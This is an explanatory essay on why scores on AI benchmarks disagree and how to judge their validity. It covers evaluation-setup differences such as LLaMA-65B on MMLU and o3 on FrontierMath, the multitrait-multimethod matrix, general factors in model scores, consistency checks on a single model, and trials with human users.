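Berriche and colleagues list four of their own choices that have reasonable alternatives. They used a language model to read the answers, counted unreadable answers as wrong, gave no credit for related hacking groups, and scored written answers instead of probabilities. A company whose software accepts only a single letter would be right to reject the language-model reader and use Primus-Merged's score of 0.3%, because the model would fail in that software. Berriche and colleagues checked that none of the eight benchmarks is meant to test formatting, and they offer their setup as a diagnostic tool rather than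 as the correct way to run the tests.

The language model that judges the answers is another possible source of error. A second model agreed with 99.6% of its verdicts, but both models could make the same mistakes.

Even people who want uniform prompts sometimes make exceptions. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models reran MMLU to compare its scores with those reported by the models' creators, and used the same prompts for every model except Claude. It published all the prompts and predictions, so readers can judge the exception for themselves.

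An evaluator who only wants to check another team's score can avoid most of this by copying that team's setup, including its flaws. Choosing a setup becomes difficult when the score is meant to measure what a model can do.

### LLaMA-65B on MMLU

In the best-known case, from 2023, users of Hugging Face's public leaderboard of open models noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the company investigated by running the same models through three programs: the original code from the Berkeley team behind MMLU, Stanford's HELM, and the EleutherAI Harness, which the leaderboard used.

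All three put five solved examples before each question, and their prompts were nearly identical. The Harness left out a line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". The scoring differed more:

- The original code compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and takes the highest.
- HELM lets the model write its answer. If the model's most likely next word is "Zygote", it gets the question wrong, even if it thought B more likely than A, C or D.
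- The Harness compares the probabilities of the full answers, each consisting of the letter and the text after it.

To get the probability of a full answer, the Harness adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of its tokens:

log P(answer) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + …

Every log probability is zero or negative, so a long answer tends to get a lower total than a short one unless the evaluator corrects for length. A model can therefore be marked wrong on a question even if it would choose the correct letter.

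| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

LLaMA-65B's MMLU scores on HELM and the Harness differ by 14.9 points, and chance can't explain a gap that large on a test of about 14,000 questions. The models' ranking changed too. Falcon-40B beat LLaMA-65B by 3.9 points on the Harness but lost to it by 7.8 with the original code.

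The Harness raised GPT-NeoX-20B's score by 7 points, so it wasn't simply stricter. With the other two programs, that model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. It may have been unable to use the letters but still able to tell which answer text was more plausible. Whatever the reason, no fixed correction would convert Harness scores into original ones.

Hugging Face didn't test the differences one at a time, so its table can't show which mattered most. Scoring the full answers is an obvious possible cause, because HELM and the original code both score letters and give nearly the same results. But users on Hugging Face's forum also found a fault in how the Harness split text into tokens, which put LLaMA models at a disadvantage. That would help explain why LLaMA-65B lost about 15 points while Falcon-40B lost only 3. Contributors later updated the Harness to match the original code.

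Checking a setup with a single model can miss a problem, as an example from the same forum thread shows. Another researcher's code gave LLaMA-65B about 63%, which seemed to confirm the original score. But the same code gave Falcon-40B only 49%, nearly 7 points below the original code's score, and a reply pointed out that the researcher's code didn't follow the original method.

Masters and colleagues misattribute the 63.7% to the Berkeley code. In Hugging Face's table, that is HELM's score, and Berkeley's is 63.6%. The difference is harmless here, but the same mix-up with the Harness's score would have produced an error of 15 points.

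### A check against HELM

A more recent comparison with HELM shows how much a test's format matters. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to study which benchmarks agree. To check their pipeline, they compared their rankings with HELM's on the 14 benchmarks and three models that both covered. The mean Spearman correlation was 0.25 on the four benchmarks they call format-sensitive and 0.74 on the other ten.

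The contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. With three models and no ties, Spearman's correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and two unrelated rankings have an even chance of reaching 0.5 or more. Desai and colleagues also chose the four benchmarks because their rankings disagreed with HELM's, which guaranteed a lower correlation on those four. The mean correlation across all 14 benchmarks is about 0.60.

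They applied that test only to the eight benchmarks with free-text answers. Four failed it, and the other four reportedly kept HELM's order, apart from a tie. If so, the six multiple-choice benchmarks must average only about 0.6 to bring the mean for the ten down to 0.74. The scores on those six were still close to HELM's, with a median error of about 7 points, so the changes in order may come from models with nearly equal scores.

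The models' answers are much better evidence that format caused the difference in scores. Desai and colleagues left out the solved examples that HELM uses to show a model what an answer should look like, but kept HELM's limit of 25 tokens on several tests. That limit is too short for a model that begins with an explanation. On Dyck, a test of closing brackets in the right order, Llama-2-70B produced no answers that the program could score.

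On bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles, models were told to reply with one word, but the correct answer to 52 of the 1,000 questions is a two-step route, such as "west north", so a model that followed the instruction got those questions wrong. Forty-seven models in the full set scored zero on all 52. Desai and colleagues dropped the four benchmarks from their study, which was sensible given faults like these.

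The two teams didn't always test the same model, either. HELM used the base versions of two Llama 2 models, while Desai and colleagues used the versions Meta trained for chat. On EntityMatching, which asks whether two database records describe the same thing, Llama-2-7B scored 85.1% in HELM's results and 17.6% in theirs. Format alone is a less likely explanation for a multiple-choice test like this one, and the difference in model version probably contributed.

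### o3 on FrontierMath

The dispute over OpenAI's o3 model shows that a developer's score can be higher than an outside evaluator's for many reasons other than cheating, which is what people tend to suspect.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath problems, while most rival models solved around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. On 18 April 2025, Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, published its own result of about 10% for the released model.

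| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Over 25% | About 10% |
| Model | Prerelease o3 | Released o3 |
| Computing power | Very high | Lower, as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell |
| Surrounding software | OpenAI's own | Epoch AI's own |
| Problems | Possibly an earlier set of 180 | 290 |

OpenAI had been open about the high computing budget. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", Dataconomy reports. OpenAI had also published a lower figure in December, which matched Epoch AI's. The two organisations disagreed much less than the headlines suggested, although most people remembered only the 25%.

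The model had also changed. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes ARC Prize, which tested o3 before its release, as saying that the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and product use. Every version on sale also used less computing power than the one ARC Prize had tested.

The article also quotes Epoch AI's suggestion that OpenAI might have used a different set of problems. This can't account for the whole drop from 25% to 10% unless Epoch AI had also removed many of the old problems. If o3 solved 25% of the earlier 180 problems, it solved 45. Even if the later 290 include all 180 and o3 failed all 110 new problems, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. Chance can't account for the whole drop either, because the 95% interval for a gap of 15 points is about 8 to 22.

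That leaves the model, the computing power and the surrounding software. Nobody outside OpenAI can separate their effects without running the December version. A similar gap appeared with the smaller o3-mini, for which OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch AI measured 11%. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that Epoch AI offered much the same explanations then, and noted that it did not fully know OpenAI's methods.

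People were more suspicious because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to many of the problems. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI admits that it didn't explain this access when it announced the partnership. The access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but an evaluator could look for signs of such training by comparing the model's scores on problems that OpenAI had seen with its scores on equally hard problems that OpenAI hadn't seen.

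Both scores for o3 are now out of date. The best score had reached 40.7% by the end of 2025, and the strongest models now solve most of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update to the test on 12 June 2026 that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

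Scores from before and after June 2026 are therefore not comparable, even for the same model. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) still describes the older version, which has 300 problems in its main tiers, while the new one has 295. Epoch AI has made its own settings easy to copy by publishing its prompt and code. It lets models run Python and ends an attempt after a million tokens.

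### Government scores and developer scores

CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, the kind of test on which a government and a developer can most easily get matching scores. The questions are multiple-choice, and the evaluator has few settings to choose.

The GPQA-Diamond match is much weaker evidence about agent benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, because a bug in the agent's tools or a tighter budget could lower those scores without affecting the GPQA-Diamond score. If a government's score on an agent benchmark falls below the developer's, the o3 case suggests comparing the model version, the budget and the surrounding software before accusing the developer of exaggeration.

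### Gains that depend on a low starting score

A pipeline fault can also make a new training method look better than it is. Researchers usually report a method's benefit as the score after training minus the score before. If their setup scores the original model too low, the reported benefit includes that shortfall.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) looked for this problem in seven popular papers that claimed to improve models' reasoning through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its answers. In most of the papers, the scores given for the models before training were well below those from the models' developers or from standardised evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model's score was lower than the original model's score in those other evaluations.

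The paper *Spurious Rewards* reported that even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the maths test MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 points for rewarding correct answers. The model's starting score in the paper was about 49%, but other teams had measured about 64%. Measured from 64%, random rewards added about 6 points and rewarding correct answers added about 14. Almost all of the 16.4-point gain reported for rewarding only the right format disappears.

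The scoring program may not have been able to read many of the original model's answers, so training could have raised the score by teaching the model to write them in a readable form. Chandak and colleagues argue that an evaluator could get the same improvement without training the model, by fixing the prompt, the length limit or the program that reads the answers.

Chandak and colleagues' comparison doesn't prove that the training did nothing else. A better setup might have raised the trained models' scores too, so they could still come out ahead of the original models. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* describes the work as an attempt at replication, but they compared published scores and didn't rerun the models. To find out whether the gains hold, someone would have to run the original and trained models through the same working pipeline. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers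 to release their trained models and their answers to individual questions, which would make this possible.

Weak baselines also occur outside language model research. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim (2024) of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve a class of physics equations faster than standard numerical methods. In 60 of them, the researchers had underreported how well the standard methods perform. Anyone checking a claimed improvement should therefore first reproduce the baseline score.

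## Different tests of the same ability or behaviour

An evaluator who can't find an earlier score on the same benchmark may find scores on another benchmark that tests the same ability. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should usually do well on the other, although their scores can differ because one set of problems may be much harder. To check this, evaluators run many models on both benchmarks and calculate how strongly the scores or rankings correlate.

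### Convergent and discriminant validity

The approach comes from psychology. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that different measures of the same construct should agree (convergent validity), and that measures of different constructs should correlate less strongly (discriminant validity). If a maths test correlates at 0.9 with another maths test, its convergent validity looks good. But if it also correlates at 0.9 with a history test, it probably isn't measuring anything specific to maths.

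Psychologists have rejected tests for this reason. In the 1930s, three parts of a well-known test of social intelligence correlated with each other at only 0.23 to 0.31. On the whole, they correlated slightly more strongly with parts of a test of mental alertness, so there was little reason to think social intelligence was a separate ability.

Agreement between two tests is stronger evidence when their methods differ. Campbell and Fiske put reliability and validity on one scale, with reliability as agreement between very similar methods at one end and validity as agreement between very different methods at the other. Rerunning the same multiple-choice questions is close to the reliability end, and comparing results from multiple-choice questions with results from written answers is further towards validity.

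Every test combines a construct with a method, and either can make two tests correlate. To separate their effects, researchers need to measure at least two constructs with at least two methods each. The table of all the correlations is called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Here is one with invented numbers, for mathematical reasoning and medical knowledge:

| | Maths, multiple-choice | Medicine, multiple-choice | Maths, written | Medicine, written |
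|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, multiple-choice | 0.90 | | | |
| Medicine, multiple-choice | 0.40 | 0.90 | | |
| Maths, written | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.85 | |
| Medicine, written | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

The cells are of four kinds, and in a good matrix they come in this order:

| Construct | Method | In the example | What it should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0.90, 0.85 | Highest, since this is each test's reliability |
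| Same | Different | 0.70, 0.65 | High, which shows convergent validity |
| Different | Same | 0.40, 0.35 | Lower |
| Different | Different | 0.20, 0.20 | Lowest |

The method accounts for the difference between the last two rows. Maths and medicine correlate at 0.20 when the methods differ and at 0.35 to 0.40 when they are the same, perhaps because some models are better than others at multiple-choice questions in any subject. If maths and medicine correlated at 0.80 within each method and the two maths tests correlated at only 0.30, the tests would mostly measure how well models handle the format. With three or more constructs, researchers should also check that they relate to each other in the same way under every method.

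Real matrices are rarely this clear. Campbell and Fiske reprint one from a study that tested people's knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts, using verbal and pictorial questions for each subject. The two mechanical tests correlated at 0.61 and the two electrical tests at 0.51. Tests that shared neither subject nor question format correlated at 0.45 and 0.49, so the electrical correlation was only slightly higher. But mechanical and electrical tests with the same question format correlated at 0.63 and 0.64, so sharing a format raised the correlation at least as much as sharing a subject.

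The purpose of a test determines whether a skill is part of the method or the ability being measured. For example, a model's ability to follow a required answer format can distort its score on a test of medical knowledge, but it is part of what an instruction-following test is meant to measure.

In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that the original guidelines use observed correlations, which measurement error distorts, and include no significance tests. More elaborate statistical models can separate constructs from methods, but they often fail to reach a usable solution, even on data simulated to suit them. Marsh and colleagues instead estimate error-free correlations from several indicators of each construct, then test whether the groups of cells really differ. Their example uses data from 18,047 students, whereas AI evaluators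 seldom have more than a few dozen suitable models, so they often have to use the simpler version.

### 53 models on 56 benchmarks

The study by Desai and colleagues is the largest application of these ideas to AI. It covers 56 benchmarks (17 of capabilities and 39 of safety) and 53 models from 31 families. They removed four saturated benchmarks and the four that failed the check against HELM discussed in the previous section, leaving 48.

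Desai and colleagues couldn't build a proper matrix because nobody has measured every construct with every method in AI. Instead, they gave each benchmark a label, such as "reasoning" or "bias", based on how its creators describe it. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the model rankings for every pair of benchmarks, and compared pairs that share a label with pairs that don't. To get confidence intervals, they resampled whole families of models, because related models tend to get similar scores.

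Benchmarks with the same capability label mostly ranked the models similarly, but those with the same safety label often didn't, and their average correlation was 0.29 lower. For refusal of harmful requests, detection of unsafe text, and bias, many of the correlations were near zero or negative.

The capability benchmarks had poor discriminant validity, however. Summarization was distinct from the other capabilities, but among the rest, two benchmarks with different capability labels correlated as strongly on average as two with the same label. For example, a reasoning benchmark correlated about as strongly with a knowledge benchmark as with another reasoning benchmark.

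Two benchmarks can rank models similarly even if the models succeed on questions for different reasons, so Desai and colleagues also looked at individual answers. They could do this for the 37 benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong. They assumed that model m answers question i correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this formula once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They hid 20% of the results and checked which version predicted them better.

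AUC measures the formula's accuracy as the chance that it gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. If using separate abilities for the two benchmarks barely improves the AUC, the benchmarks may measure the same thing.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
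| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| Two with the same capability label | 0.012 |
| Two with the same safety label | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

The results mostly match the correlations. The reasoning benchmarks are, if anything, less like each other than like the knowledge benchmarks. But the gains are all small, and there is no agreed size at which a gain shows that two constructs are separate. The paper's confidence intervals for these gains are very narrow because they come from resampling questions, not models, so they don't show how much the gains would change with another set of models.

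The last row is less impressive than it looks. Desai and colleagues treat the separation of over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) from refusal as a success. Higher scores mean better behaviour on both kinds of benchmark, and the average correlation between them is −0.42. A simple tendency to refuse would produce this pattern, since it raises the refusal score and lowers the over-refusal score. A formula with one ability per model can't represent two tests whose scores move in opposite directions. The paper describes reversing the scores to deal with this for privacy and unsafe behaviour, but not for over-refusal, so part of the 0.062 may come from the direction of the scoring.

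The main findings don't depend on old models. When Desai and colleagues split the models by release date, the difference in average correlation between capability and safety benchmarks was 0.21 for those released before October 2024 and 0.38 for newer ones.

### Does format matter more than the construct?

Desai and colleagues also checked whether the test method affected scores. Several bias benchmarks have separate scores for gender and race. If gender bias is a distinct trait, the gender score on one benchmark should agree with the gender score on another. But the correlation between scores for different groups on the same benchmark was on average 0.72 higher than the correlation between scores for the same group on different benchmarks. Bias against all groups can't explain this, because it should show up on all the benchmarks.

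They then tested the effect of scoring format, using the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. Each benchmark was either multiple-choice, free-response with exact matching, or free-response with a language model as judge. They used a regression to predict the correlation between two benchmarks from whether the pair shared a label and whether it shared a format. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for label, so a shared format was the better predictor of agreement. When they grouped the formats into just judge-scored and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for label fell to about zero.

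This doesn't show that format generally matters more than the construct, because the two overlap almost completely here. All but one of the refusal benchmarks use a judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks do. The exception is a multiple-choice test from a collection called SGBench, and the regression can separate the effect of using a judge from the effect of testing refusal only through that test. Apart from that, format does better than construct mainly because results on reasoning and comprehension benchmarks agree despite the different labels, which the earlier correlations already showed.

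The exception is SGBench, whose model rankings are closer to those of other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those of the other refusal benchmarks. The format could be the reason, but SGBench may also measure something other than refusal. Picking the safer of two answers requires knowing which one is safer, and a model can know this and still comply with a harmful request. Researchers would need more multiple-choice tests of refusal and some judge-scored tests of reasoning to settle the question.

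### Is BBQ a test of bias?

BBQ is a popular bias benchmark. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy was the only bias measure in the release reports for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one BBQ question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may have read the text carelessly.

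Earlier research had suggested that BBQ accuracy behaves like a reasoning test. Desai and colleagues checked this with a relabelling statistic:

(average |ρ| with reasoning benchmarks) − (average |ρ| with other bias benchmarks),

where |ρ| is the size of the Spearman correlation, ignoring its sign. A positive result means that the benchmark fits better with reasoning. For BBQ accuracy the result was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23.

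That is good evidence that BBQ accuracy depends partly on reasoning, so a company shouldn't treat higher accuracy as proof that a new model is less biased. It is weaker evidence that BBQ accuracy doesn't measure bias at all, because the other bias benchmarks often disagree with each other, and even an excellent measure of bias might not correlate well with them. Companies could also report BBQ's separate bias score, which reflects whether wrong answers follow stereotypes, alongside accuracy.

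DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, had a similar result. Models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and score worse if their predictions differ between groups. A model that knows more about real income inequality may therefore look less fair. The statistic for moving this benchmark from bias to knowledge was 0.14 (p = 0.002). But Desai and colleagues chose to test this benchmark because they had seen in the same data that it correlated with knowledge benchmarks, so the p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

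The statistic supports relabelling some tests but not others. OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, fitted its own label better than reasoning, knowledge or comprehension, with results between −0.62 and −0.52.

### Does a weak correlation make a test invalid?

If two bias benchmarks rank models differently, it is tempting to conclude that at least one of them is invalid. That conclusion depends on three premises:

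1. Both benchmarks are meant to measure the same construct.
2. Good measures of that construct would correlate strongly across models.
3. The true correlation is weak, and doesn't just look weak because of noise or a narrow range of scores.

Benchmarks grouped under one label can measure different things. Desai and colleagues group three benchmarks under "unsafe behavior". One tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons, one tests sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and one covers risks from advanced AI. There is little reason to expect a model that flatters its users to know more about weapons, so a weak correlation between these benchmarks suggests that the shared label is wrong and doesn't justify discarding the benchmarks themselves.

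Even tests that share a narrow label can differ, as Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) found in *BenchBrowser*. BenchBrowser is a search tool that takes a description of what someone wants to test and finds relevant questions among about 70,000 from more than 20 collections of benchmarks. Diddee and colleagues ranked eight models on established benchmarks for particular skills and topics, then on questions the tool had found for the same skills and topics. They used only cases where human reviewers had rated the questions, on average, as at least partially relevant.

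Some model rankings stayed similar from one test to another, while others partly or completely reversed. The models that did best on a multiple-choice test of Hindu knowledge could rank almost last on questions from HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models choose how a text continues. The knowledge test includes a question about which gods people associate with a flying elephant, while HellaSwag includes a how-to article on learning about ancient Hinduism, which a model can probably continue sensibly without knowing much about the religion.

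Diddee and colleagues give three reasons for the reversals:

- **Format and scoring.** The topic is the same, but success means something different, as in the Hindu example.
- **Different tasks with one name.** "Solving puzzles" covers both counting coloured objects on a desk and helping someone with their first crossword.
- **Recall or application.** One programming question asks for a short function, while another asks how to deal with a situation in a job interview.

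Only the first of these is clearly a difference in method. In the other two, the benchmarks test different skills, so both could be valid.

Diddee and colleagues probably overestimate the divergence, though. They allow for noise by checking how well a small sample from the established benchmark reproduces the full benchmark's ranking. But their main comparison is between two small samples, which would agree less well even if the questions were interchangeable. For ordinary correlations, if two such samples correlate at 0.6, each correlates with a very long version of the test at √0.6, or about 0.77. Sampling noise alone would then produce a gap of 0.17. However, an appendix compares samples of equal size, and this problem can't easily explain a full reversal of the rankings.

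The second premise fails if the construct has several dimensions. Suppose each test score is a mixture of one shared construct and unrelated influences, and the tests correlate with the construct at λ₁ and λ₂. The correlation between the tests is then

ρ = λ₁ × λ₂.

Two tests that each correlate at 0.8 with the same trait will correlate with each other at 0.64, if that trait is all they have in common. But if bias in hiring advice and bias in medical advice are separate traits, an accurate test of one can have zero correlation with an accurate test of the other.

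A single score can also measure more than one thing. Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of 1,000 questions. A low score can therefore mean that a model lacks the knowledge or that it refuses to share it. Both are reassuring, but there is no reason to expect models that know less to refuse more.

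The premise also fails for composite scores, whose parts don't have to correlate. Doctors assess newborns with the APGAR score, which adds up points for five signs: heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. The total is useful even if the signs don't correlate, because a baby with a problem in any of them may need help. A company could likewise add up a chatbot's biases in hiring, lending and medical advice, even if models that do badly in one area do well in another. It would then need to check whether the total covers the right areas and predicts actual harm.

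If benchmark creators could use this defence after the fact, it would excuse any disappointing correlation, so they should say in advance whether they expect the parts to correlate. Many benchmarks don't precisely define the construct they measure, which makes it hard to tell whether a benchmark measures bias badly or defines it differently.

The third premise fails if measurement error or a narrow spread of scores has weakened the correlation. The same two tests might correlate strongly across a wider range of models.

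If all three premises hold, at least one of the tests is a poor measure, but the correlation doesn't show which. Campbell and Fiske suggest looking at what else each test correlates with. The evidence on BBQ accuracy is useful here because it suggests what the benchmark may be measuring instead.

### The general factor

Two tests can also correlate strongly without measuring the same specific ability. Larger models with better training tend to do better at almost everything, so a geography test and an algebra test may rank models similarly even though the subjects have little in common. Researchers call such a shared influence a general factor. If two tests each correlate with it at 0.8 and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.64.

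*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reviews earlier evidence of a single factor underlying models' scores on different tasks. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks across 29 models. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found an average of 0.73 across 591 models, and a single factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores.

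A general factor may explain why Desai and colleagues couldn't tell knowledge from reasoning. They didn't control for one, and they list this as a limitation. If evaluators have a measure g of general ability, they can remove its effect on the correlation between tests 1 and 2 with the formula for a partial correlation:

(ρ₁₂ − ρ₁g × ρ₂g) / √((1 − ρ₁g²)(1 − ρ₂g²)).

Suppose two maths tests correlate at 0.80, a maths test and a history test correlate at 0.64, and all three tests correlate with g at 0.8. The raw correlations look fairly similar, but after adjusting for g, the correlation between the maths tests is (0.80 − 0.64) / 0.36 ≈ 0.44, and the one between maths and history is zero. The labels "reasoning" and "knowledge" might or might not be useful after the same adjustment.

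Latent factor models do this for many tests at once, without needing a separate measure of general ability. They describe a model's scores as

x = Lf + e.

Here x is the list of scores and f is a shorter list of hidden abilities, or factors. The loadings in L measure how much each score depends on each factor, and e is the part of each score that the test doesn't share with the others. Researchers choose the loadings and factors that best reproduce the observed correlations. If two maths tests load on the same factor and a history test doesn't, the maths tests have both convergent and discriminant validity. The model can assign the effect of an odd prompt or a strict answer format to e, whereas a simple average of the benchmarks mixes it with ability.

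Kearns analysed the results of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell only to 0.48 after removing the effect of model size, so size explains some of the agreement but not most of it. In an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected model size.

His alternative lets model size influence the factors directly, and it rescales the scores because accuracy can't keep rising in a straight line as it approaches 100%. In this version the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variation, so no single factor dominated.

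Kearns attributes this to taking size into account, but his results suggest it came from rescaling the scores. When he rescaled them and left size out, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%, almost exactly the same as with size included. Both main factors in the full model also still rose with size. So a dominant factor can be partly a product of how researchers scale the scores, and including size in the model doesn't remove its influence from the factors.

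The new factors may not predict anything better either. Kearns left out each task in turn and predicted the strongest models' scores on it. His method did better than a standard alternative on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error wasn't significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from one task. His sample also includes nearly every model on a public leaderboard, and many of these are presumably variants of one another. Ilić and Gignac had cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591 to reduce such overlap.

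Even a clear general factor is hard to interpret. In the matrix of mechanical and electrical facts, one analyst attributed about 61% of the systematic variation to a general factor. This factor could have come from real competence, such as workshop experience, or from what the tests had in common as tests, including multiple-choice questions and how much people cared about doing well. Campbell and Fiske concluded that no one could tell without more varied methods and traits. The 19 tasks that Kearns used have the same limitation because they are all multiple-choice.

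If the general factor is real ability, removing it can remove what an evaluator wants to measure. A company choosing a model to do its accounts probably doesn't mind if the model's skill at accounting comes from general ability. The adjustment matters more for safety claims, because a score that rises with general ability could make a more capable model look safer even if its developer did nothing to improve safety.

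### When one model gives incompatible answers

Correlations between tests require results from many models, and they don't reflect how high the scores are. An evaluator with only one model can instead ask it for the same judgement in two ways and check whether the answers are compatible. This works even for questions with no correct answer, such as how much a policy is worth.

Economists have long had this problem with things that nobody sells, such as clean rivers. In stated-preference surveys, they ask people how they would vote on a policy at a given cost, and check whether the answers make sense together. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, gave a published survey on water quality to six language models. Each model advised a household of four on whether to vote for an improvement that would cost it a yearly tax for five years. The tax ranged from $20 to $3,000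 a year. In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling had asked four of the models for the highest tax the household should accept.

| Model | Advice at $3,000 a year | Highest acceptable tax |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes every time | $575 to $1,650 |
| GPT-4o mini | Yes 87% of the time | $400 to $1,200 |

The last column gives the range of the median answers across nine versions of the policy. A household that should pay at most $1,650 shouldn't vote for a tax of $3,000. The different incomes assumed in the two formats make this conflict worse, because the household in the open question earned $100,000 and should be willing to pay more than the household in the votes, which earned $75,000.

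Economic theory helps to show which format failed, because it predicts that support for a policy will fall as its price rises. Haiku voted yes in all 600 draws in the first round, whatever the tax, so its votes can't be used to estimate what the policy is worth. It may lean towards yes. Alexander and Kling always listed No first and haven't yet tried the other order.

The open question isn't a reliable substitute, because the answers depend on whether the model reasons first. Haiku's answers were 2.8 times as large when it could reason before giving a figure as when it gave only a number. GPT-4o's were 2.3 times as large.

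Other checks come from theory and need only one model. For example, cleaning up a whole region that includes the household's own watershed should be worth at least as much as cleaning up that watershed alone, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o gave the regional cleanup a lower value in five of eight comparisons.

The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every check of this kind that Alexander and Kling could score. But neither was given the open question, so it is unknown whether their answers would stay consistent in a different format. The values implied by their votes were also about four and six times those implied by people's answers in the original survey. Consistent answers can still be wrong, and a model could pass the same checks by always recommending a fixed share of income, with a discount for distant rivers.

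## Test scores and studies of people

Two coding benchmarks can rank models in the same order even if neither predicts which model helps programmers most. To find out whether a benchmark predicts this, evaluators have to compare its scores with what happens when people use the models.

Criterion validity is the degree to which a test agrees with an outcome that people care about for its own sake, which psychologists call the criterion. For a driving theory test, the criterion might be accidents, and the test has criterion validity if people who score higher go on to have fewer.

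The direct way to check an AI benchmark would be to measure how much each of several models, perhaps 20, helps people do a job, and correlate the results with the models' scores. This is rarely practical, because a trial with people can take months and usually tests one tool or one set of tools. Evaluators tend to have one benchmark score and one trial result, and have to work out whether the two are consistent.

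### Why both can be right

A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks that a model gets right by itself. A trial estimates an effect:

effect = average outcome with the model − average outcome without it.

Suppose a model is right on 80% of tasks, and people ask it about 40% of their tasks and always accept its answer. Beginners who get half of their tasks right without help would get

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 80% = 62%

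right with the model, a gain of 12 points. Experts who get 90% right without help would fall to 86%. Real experts would catch some of the model's mistakes, so they would probably do better than that. Still, the same score of 80% is compatible with a gain, a loss or no effect at all.

Benchmarks and trials typically differ in four ways:

| | Benchmark | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | The model alone | A person who can use the model |
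| Quality of use | Often close to the best the evaluator can get | Whatever the participants manage |
| Length of task | Often minutes | Hours to months |
| Population | None | One particular group, such as students |

Length matters because a long task offers more chances to fail. Someone with a 40% chance of completing each of three tasks will complete all three only about 6% of the time, if the chances are independent. If a model raises each chance to 50%, that figure nearly doubles, but only to 12.5%. A study that counts only the people who finish everything can easily miss an improvement of this size.

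Whether the average or the best case matters more depends on the decision. A company buying a chatbot for its staff wants to know the average effect. A government worried about misuse also needs to know what the most skilled user could do, which an average over ordinary volunteers doesn't measure.

### METR's 2025 trial of software developers

The best-known conflict between benchmarks and a trial comes from software development. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, splitting large ones into pieces that would take an hour or two, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Because each developer worked both with and without AI, differences in skill between developers don't bias the comparison.

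The programmer Simon Willison quotes the main result: developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards estimated that it had cut their time by 20%.

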